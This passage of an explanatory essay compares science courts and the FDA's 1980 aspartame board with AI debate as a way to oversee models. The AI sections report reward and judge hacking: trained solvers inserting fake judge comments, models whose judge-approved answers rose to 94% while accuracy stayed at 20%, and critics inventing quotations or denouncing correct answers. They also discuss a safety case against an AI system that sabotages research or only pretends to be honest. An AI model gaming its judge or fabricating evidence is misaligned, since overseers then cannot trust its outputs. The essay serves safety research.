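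Judges who benefited ended up within three points of the critic's score, which suggests that the critic's quality largely determines how good the verdict can be. Removing all the rebuttals made no measurable difference. One objection from the critic was enough, provided the judge could check it. Kantrowitz had instead expected much of the benefit to come from the two sides questioning each other, though a computer program is unusually easy for a judge to check alone.

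The best argument for technically trained judges is that someone who can read code can work through the critic's example and find out whether an objection is serious, while a layperson may see only that it sounds serious.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Even a judge who checks will make mistakes, and the pattern of those mistakes matters more than the number. Suppose one judge answers 70% of questions correctly and errs at random. A second judge answers 95% correctly, but the other 5% involve arguments about relative risk, which this judge always misjudges. Told that a chemical doubles the chance of a rare disease, the second judge overestimates the danger, although the chance has only risen from one in a million to two in a million.

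The second judge would be far better than the erratic one if debaters couldn't choose what to argue about, but they can. Once a dishonest debater can turn 30% of debates into arguments about relative risk, the honest side wins only 70% of all debates, the same as with the erratic judge. If the dishonest debater can do this in more than 50% of debates, lying wins more often than honesty, and training would reward a debater for doing it.

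Repeating the judgment also helps with independent errors but not with shared ones. The majority verdict of twenty-five erratic judges will be right about 98% of the time if they err independently, but if they all overreact to relative risk, they will unanimously reach the wrong verdict.

In 2025 Irving proposed a change to the rules that would tolerate some systematic errors. The developer assumes that human judgments are wrong on at most a small share of questions, say 1%, without knowing which. The opponent may then overrule that share of judgments, as follows:

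1. Before the debate, the developer saves a copy of the opponent.
2. The developer shows the copy a sample of questions and confirms that it would overrule the human judgment on no more than 1% of them.
3. The two debaters argue as usual.
4. Whenever the argument depends on a judgment that the saved copy would overrule, the opponent may replace it with any answer it likes.

The developer resets the copy after each question so that it cannot adapt its choices to earlier ones. If the debaters have unlimited ability, the proposer can win only with an argument that survives whichever 1% of judgments the opponent attacks. The opponent can overrule a single human judgment on which a conclusion rests, but it may not be able to overrule enough of them when thirty studies support the conclusion and any twenty would do.

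Irving acknowledged that it is difficult to decide which questions the 1% refers to. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but debaters may learn in training to ask strange ones, nearly all of which fall within that 1%. A developer can see which questions the debaters ask, but still has to assume that people answer 99% of them correctly. A reader raised the opposite worry that if the 1% covers questions of every kind, it could include all the judgments about one narrow topic, and the opponent could then overrule everything relevant to the dispute.

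Nobody knows how to set the figure either. Irving suggested having larger teams of experts recheck a sample of judgments, which works only where experts can find the answer. He also suggested, without much enthusiasm, raising the allowance until the system stops making progress and then lowering it slightly. That would base the allowance on how much error the system can tolerate, and people's actual error rate might be higher.

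### Several judges instead of one

The Task Force wanted at least three judges, and some AI debate researchers want juries for a similar reason. A debater that has found one judge's weakness may fail against two others who don't share it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata made this case on theoretical grounds in 2026 and warned that a jury with shared biases would keep its mistakes.

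Carro and colleagues tested juries by combining the verdicts of people who had read a debate. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest of any procedure tested with people. With an ordinary majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, so after the debate, weighting the votes gave the right answer in only two more groups than counting them equally.

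Most of this rise of nearly 20 points came from reading the debate, not from the jury. After reading it, individual judges in the same pool were right 61.3% of the time. Voting added about one point to that, and weighted voting added about four. If the judges in each group of three had made independent mistakes, a majority vote would have raised accuracy from 61.3% to about 67%.

Discussion did not improve accuracy. In a separate condition, people who read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A science court following this result would have its three judges write down their verdicts before conferring.

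Voting helps less when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time. To find how often at least two are right, add up the chance that each of the three possible pairs is right. This counts the cases where all three are right three times, so subtract them twice. With independent judges, the result is

3 × 0.7² − 2 × 0.7³ = 1.470 − 0.686 = 78.4%.

Now let the correlation between their mistakes be 0.7. The chance that a given pair are both right rises from 49% to 63.7%. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a standard statistical model, the beta-binomial, for larger groups, and it puts the chance that all three are right at 60.3%. The majority is then right

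3 × 0.637 − 2 × 0.603 = 70.5%

of the time, or 70.4% without the rounding. Two extra judges have bought less than half a point. More judges barely help, since the same model gives about 71% however large the panel becomes. Nine independent judges would reach 90%.

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for AI judges. Yang and colleagues had models choose the better of two responses, and asked each model to make the same choice several times with some randomness in its answers. The correlation between each model's mistakes was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. One small Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% as a panel of three and 48.2% as a panel of five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

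Shared mistakes become more harmful when AI judges confer. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, told some copies to hold the false belief, and let them discuss the debate. A copy in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for copies in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the minority changed its answer 53.8% of the time, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Outnumbered copies switched more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even though the copies that were right had been more confident.

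Discussion improved a panel of seven AI judges with different personas, drawn from five models, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but a panel of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The researchers varied the models and the personas together, so either could explain the difference. A developer adding a third judge to a panel of two would do better to choose one that fails on different questions from the first two than to pick the one with the highest score. If the first two are each right 70% of the time and always fail together, a third that is right 80% of the time would not change the panel's decisions, because the first two would outvote it whenever it disagreed.

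## What the verdict is used for

A science court would have had no power to enforce its findings. Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, which argues for a new, less elitist court, explains that Kantrowitz meant the findings as advice to Congress and the president. Some critics doubted that the public would treat a ruling from eminent judges as mere advice. Barry Commoner, Dorothy Nelkin and the political scientists Albert Matheny and Bruce Williams feared that the findings would carry more authority than the evidence justified and would discourage scientists from disagreeing.

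Suppose the court concluded from a few animal studies that a food additive was, on balance, safe. Newspapers would probably report the finding and leave out "on balance". A researcher who later found tumours in rats would have to explain why the court had been wrong, and might have struggled to get a grant to look for them.

An expert's claim can acquire this kind of authority without any science court. Sevier describes the case of Sally Clark, an English lawyer convicted of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in one family was 1 in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring the chance of one cot death, 1 in 8,543, but squaring is valid only if the two deaths are independent. A genetic or environmental cause could make a second death much more likely. The lawyers, the trial judge and several appeal judges all missed the error, and Clark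 spent more than three years in prison. Her lawyers had been free to attack the figure, so an adversary hearing doesn't always prevent a false claim from gaining authority.

A science court also ran the opposite risk, that officials would ignore it. Its advice could restrain the elected officials who had avoided Kantrowitz only if the public paid attention. Officials could also cite only the findings that suited a policy.

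### The aspartame board

In 1980 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a hearing that resembled a science court, except that its verdict had legal force. The hearing concerned aspartame, an artificial sweetener that the drug company G. D. Searle wanted to sell. The FDA had approved it for dry foods in 1974, but John Olney and James Turner objected. Olney was a psychiatrist who had studied how certain amino acids damage animals' brains, and Turner was a lawyer who also represented a consumer group. They gave up their right to a formal hearing in exchange for the FDA's first Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of three outside scientists.

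The board took more than five years to meet, mainly because investigators had found problems in Searle's research records. Auditors spent over two years checking 15 studies and concluded that they were authentic. GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), an audit for a US senator, describes how the agency then chose the judges. The objectors, Searle and the FDA's own food scientists each nominated five people, and the acting Commissioner picked one from each list, which gave the board a neuroanatomist, a pathologist and a nutritional biochemist.

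FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981), published in the government's Federal Register, lists the questions put to the board. In short, they were:

1. Does aspartame, alone or with the flavouring glutamate, pose a risk of brain damage, mental retardation or hormonal problems?
2. Can it cause brain tumours in rats?
3. Given the answers, should the agency allow it in food, and with what labels?

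Kantrowitz would have given his judges the first two questions and left the third to the agency. The law did at least specify how the board should get from the facts to the decision. A company that wants to sell a food additive must establish a "reasonable certainty" that it is harmless, and the FDA doesn't have to prove it dangerous. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company has to do more tests.

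The board heard three days of testimony, from 30 January to 1 February 1980, and announced its decision on 1 October. It found no added risk of brain damage from aspartame. Aspartame contains phenylalanine, an amino acid that can harm a fetus if the mother has too much in her blood. A 60-kilogram adult would have to swallow about 600 sweetener tablets, or drink 24 litres of sweetened drinks, at one sitting to reach even the strict limit set for pregnant women.

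The tumour question was harder. In one of Searle's two-year studies, GAO's figures for brain tumours come to this:

| Dose of aspartame | Rats | Brain tumours | Share with a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Lowest | 80 | 4 | 5.0% |
| Second | 80 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Third | 80 | 5 | 6.3% |
| Highest | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

The share does not rise steadily with the dose. But the board grouped the two lower doses together and the two higher doses together, which gave shares of about 3% and 4%, and saw a possible effect of dose. It also believed that two treated rats had died of tumours at only 8 and 16 weeks old.

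In a second study, rats that ate aspartame had no more tumours than rats that didn't. However, 3.5% of the untreated rats had brain tumours, and Olney cited research that put the normal rate below 0.1%. The board called the 3.5% figure "bizarre" and discounted the study. It concluded that the evidence did not rule out that aspartame causes tumours, and it withdrew the approval pending further tests.

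### Why the Commissioner reversed the board

The board's decision was binding unless the FDA's Commissioner overturned it. In July 1981 the Commissioner accepted the finding on brain damage, reversed the one on tumours and approved aspartame.

The main reason was that the Commissioner took a different view of how often untreated rats get brain tumours. The Commissioner thought the studies with very low rates were flawed, because a researcher who examines brains carelessly is much more likely to miss a tumour than to invent one. The National Cancer Institute had data on untreated rats of the same strain, from the same supplier and tested by the laboratory that Searle used. Tumours had appeared in 8 of those 368 rats, or 2.2%. In Searle's main studies combined, 7 of 356 untreated rats had tumours, or about 2%. If those rates were normal, the study the board had discounted was usable, and it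 showed no effect.

The Commissioner also found mistakes in the board's reading of the other study. The two rats that supposedly died young had lived to about 69 and 76 weeks. The apparent effect of dose depended largely on one rat's unusual tumour. Tumours of that type normally start in embryonic tissue, but the rat ate no aspartame until it was four weeks old. The Commissioner cited a new Japanese study that had found no increase in brain tumours.

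Some of these grounds are stronger than others. A panel of agency scientists who advised the Commissioner agreed that the board should not have combined the dose groups. But they thought the unusual tumour belonged in the statistical analysis, because researchers can't drop tumours at will. The Japanese study arrived after the hearing, so nobody had questioned it in front of the board, and a government lawyer on the panel thought the Commissioner could not rely on it. The Commissioner said the other evidence was enough.

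Three of the five panel members who reviewed the tumour question remained unconvinced that aspartame was safe. One of them, the statistician Satya Dubey, called the data "worrisome" in a memo that UPI's *NutraSweet* (1987) quotes. The panel's statisticians calculated that Searle's studies had only about a 28% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point rise in the tumour rate. Other members replied that the enormous doses fed to the rats made up for the small groups.

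The board and the Commissioner applied the same burden of proof but disagreed about whether Searle had met it. The burden still mattered, because if the law had required the FDA to prove harm, the board's finding that the studies "do not rule out" tumours would have left aspartame on sale. Cranor feared that the public would take an inconclusive finding about a chemical to mean it was safe. That couldn't happen here, because Congress had already decided that doubt counted against the company.

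The case offers some reassurance about false authority, because neither the board's verdict nor the Commissioner's silenced critics. When GAO surveyed researchers years later, 12 of the 69 who replied still had major concerns about aspartame. The Commissioner kept the finding that favoured approval and rejected the one that didn't, but GAO found no evidence of outside pressure. The Commissioner also had to answer the board's argument in detail, in print, where critics could find the weak points. That is roughly what Kantrowitz wanted from an official who disagreed with a science court.

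### When the verdict is a reward

In AI debate, the verdict becomes a reward for training the model, and nobody publishes a decision explaining what the judge got wrong. Because the model learns from these rewards, a judge's repeated errors matter much more than its occasional ones. Suppose a judge slightly favours any solution that claims to have been double-checked. This might never matter in one public hearing, but over many thousands of debates a model will learn to claim that it has double-checked everything.

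Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. When the errors are a judge's, it is more specifically called judge hacking. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports an example from training without an opponent. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, with a reward that depended on whether a judge model, which never saw the correct answers, approved their answers. During training, the share of answers the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. By the end, at least 74% of answers were both wrong and approved. Zhou attributes this to judges rating finished answers by how plausible they are.

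A critic might prevent this by pointing out the flaws in a plausible answer. Most debate experiments can't show whether it does, because they measure the verdicts but don't train a model on them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, for instance, treats the value of its verdicts for training as out of scope.

### A critic that protected the judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on a judge's verdicts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Some of them had also tested weak judges in 2024. They used difficult competition-style mathematics problems. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters, a solver that wrote a solution and a critic that wrote a short reply. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The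 solver's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

The judge voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. In the baseline, the judge saw the solution without criticism. A third version skipped the judge and rewarded the solver for matching the true answer, which gave a rough upper limit on what training could achieve. In the first two versions, the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

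They measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. The coefficient can be low even when a judge is usually right. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge approves 74 of those but also 24 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge is right 75% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.08 because it approves almost every solution, right or wrong.

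In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's coefficient fell steadily. The solver had learned to insert comments in its solutions written as if by the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

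With a critic, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. The peak was also a little higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on true answers. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points, and they are right. A developer whose questions have no known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so can't stop training at the best moment.

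The evidence has some weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues compared four debate runs with three baseline runs and a single run on true answers. They calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The solver also learned more slowly in debate, because the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could itself delay hacking, so the critic may not account for all of the delay. Slower learning less easily explains why the solver in debate, even late in training, did not develop the hacking behaviours seen in the baseline.

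A further experiment suggests why judge hacking is so easy to learn. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver rewarded for true answers became much worse at new problems, but the solver rewarded by the judge lost less of its ability to earn reward from the judge on them. They attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on every problem, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. A trick that works on a few problems can therefore work on others.

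### Critics that learned to mislead

The critic can hack the judge too. In preliminary runs without a length limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer replies and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers fixed this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalties for exceeding them. They believe hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. But a word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error at length.

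Even with the limit, the critic didn't become an impartial reviewer. Its instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but later it rarely conceded and raised ambiguities such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Training also overrode the instructions, with a better result, when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. The solver learned to ignore them and solve the problems. In the long run, the judge's rewards evidently affect behavior more than the prompt does.

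Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, found that the critic won more decisively. They also trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, with a small Llama model or a stronger Qwen model as the judge. Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the small judge, debate did better than training without a critic but worse than training on true answers. In the version where the critic spoke twice, however, the judges increasingly rejected correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposal at first, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

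Proposals were able to improve while the verdicts got worse because training responds to the difference between how often correct and wrong proposals win. Suppose the judge rejects 98% of wrong proposals and 90% of correct ones. Correct proposals still win five times as often as wrong ones, 10% of the time compared with 2%, so training continues to favour them. If the critic becomes persuasive enough to get everything rejected, the difference disappears and the proposer can no longer learn from the verdicts.

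Wells and colleagues blame two of their rules, which rewarded the critic only for getting proposals rejected and gave it the last word. Kenton and colleagues' main experiment also had both rules, yet its judge remained stable, so these rules can't fully explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, nearly all of which the untrained model could solve. If 95 of 100 proposals are correct, a critic can win only five debates honestly and has a lot to gain from lying, whereas if 70 are correct, it has 30 real errors to find.

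The length limit is the better-supported explanation, because Kenton and colleagues saw their own critic dominate when there was no limit. The judge's ability also matters. When they weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Giving the solver a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. The solver's rebuttals were not fully honest either, and relied on capital letters and accusations.

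The same weights played both solver and critic, so the model that learned better mathematics also learned to fabricate evidence when it acted as critic. A developer may intend to use only the solver after training, but nobody in this experiment measured whether what the model learned as critic affects its behaviour on other tasks.

### Testing the rules without training

Because training runs are expensive, Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* simulated training instead. The research group generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each criticism. It then selected the solutions and replies that a judge scored highest. The main results cover 28 problems in coding, formal proof and visual puzzles.

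On the coding problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest reduced accuracy, but adding a critic reversed this. Selecting the critic's most effective replies made no detectable difference, so a critic given only good instructions did about as well as an optimized one. A rebuttal helped on coding and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the critic must learn alongside the solver. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions turns up only tricks that the model already uses fairly often. Over a long training run, the model can learn new ones, including tricks that work against a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect a trick that training would carry over from one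 question to another, and this is the kind of hacking that Kenton and colleagues found easiest to learn.

### What a safety case needs from the verdicts

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. It makes four main claims:

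1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share will not grow much during use, because training continues.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim can be true even if the verdicts are bad. For example, Wells and colleagues' critic got better at the game by learning to denounce correct proposals. The second claim depends on the verdicts, so it needs evidence that human judgments have only limited systematic error and that the model standing in for human judges reproduces their judgments accurately. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They suggest comparing judges' verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but acknowledge that the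 results may not carry over to other fields.

The third claim also depends on the verdicts. Every answer the system gives during use would be debated, and the developer would retrain the system at intervals. This corrects drift away from what the judge rewards, but if the judge rewards the wrong thing, retraining keeps the system doing it.

The fourth claim is mostly about the setting. In the sketch, the research system works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a paper, and is then reset. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible. The total harm before the developer corrects the system is then at most the harm from the worst single decision multiplied by the number of decisions between rounds of training. If no decision can cost more than £100 and the developer retrains after every thousand decisions, errors can cost at most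 £100,000 between rounds.

But the fourth claim takes its error rate from the second and third, so it also depends indirectly on the verdicts. The sketch includes a final check in which the system's paper must survive several separate debates. This would catch an error that the judge misses occasionally, but not one that it misses every time.

Kenton and colleagues' results weakly support the second claim, since they show a judge remaining reliable while a model trains against it. They don't establish how often a system at the end of training would be wrong about questions outside mathematics. Buhl and colleagues said in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

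### Using a debate to make one decision

A company might instead hold a debate once, to help decide whether to release a new model. A single wrong verdict could then do great harm, and later training might come too late to undo it. Buhl and colleagues say their third claim fails in such high-stakes uses. The company would need other evidence that the system behaves as well in use as it did in training, including evidence that it was not just pretending to be honest.

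The verdict would also have an audience again, since regulators and the public would want to know why they should accept it. The company could be tempted to announce that "the debate found the model safe", as though this settled the matter. Commoner's fear about false authority would then apply to a company that had chosen the question, supplied both debaters and trained the judge.

Sevier, who ran experiments on science courts, argues that public approval of a decision-making body depends largely on the perceptions that it gets the facts and the law right and that it gives people a voice in the proceedings, which he calls procedural legitimacy. He thinks earlier science courts failed partly because their designers pursued accuracy and neglected voice. In his experiments, the mixed procedure that litigants preferred did better on both perceptions.

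This fits what happened in Minnesota, where the farmers wanted a judge they could vote out and an agenda that included their land. It also suggests that people would distrust a release decision based on two copies of a company's model arguing in private, even if the method had an excellent record on test questions. The company could let outsiders nominate judges and add questions, as the FDA let Olney do when he raised the tumour issue. It could also publish the transcript and the reasons for its decision.

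People could accept a wrong verdict because the procedure gave everyone a voice, so the company would have to test separately whether its debates reach correct verdicts. It would also have to decide beforehand what to do if a debate was inconclusive. The company would then have to wait if it must show that the model is safe, but could release the model if somebody else must show that it is dangerous.
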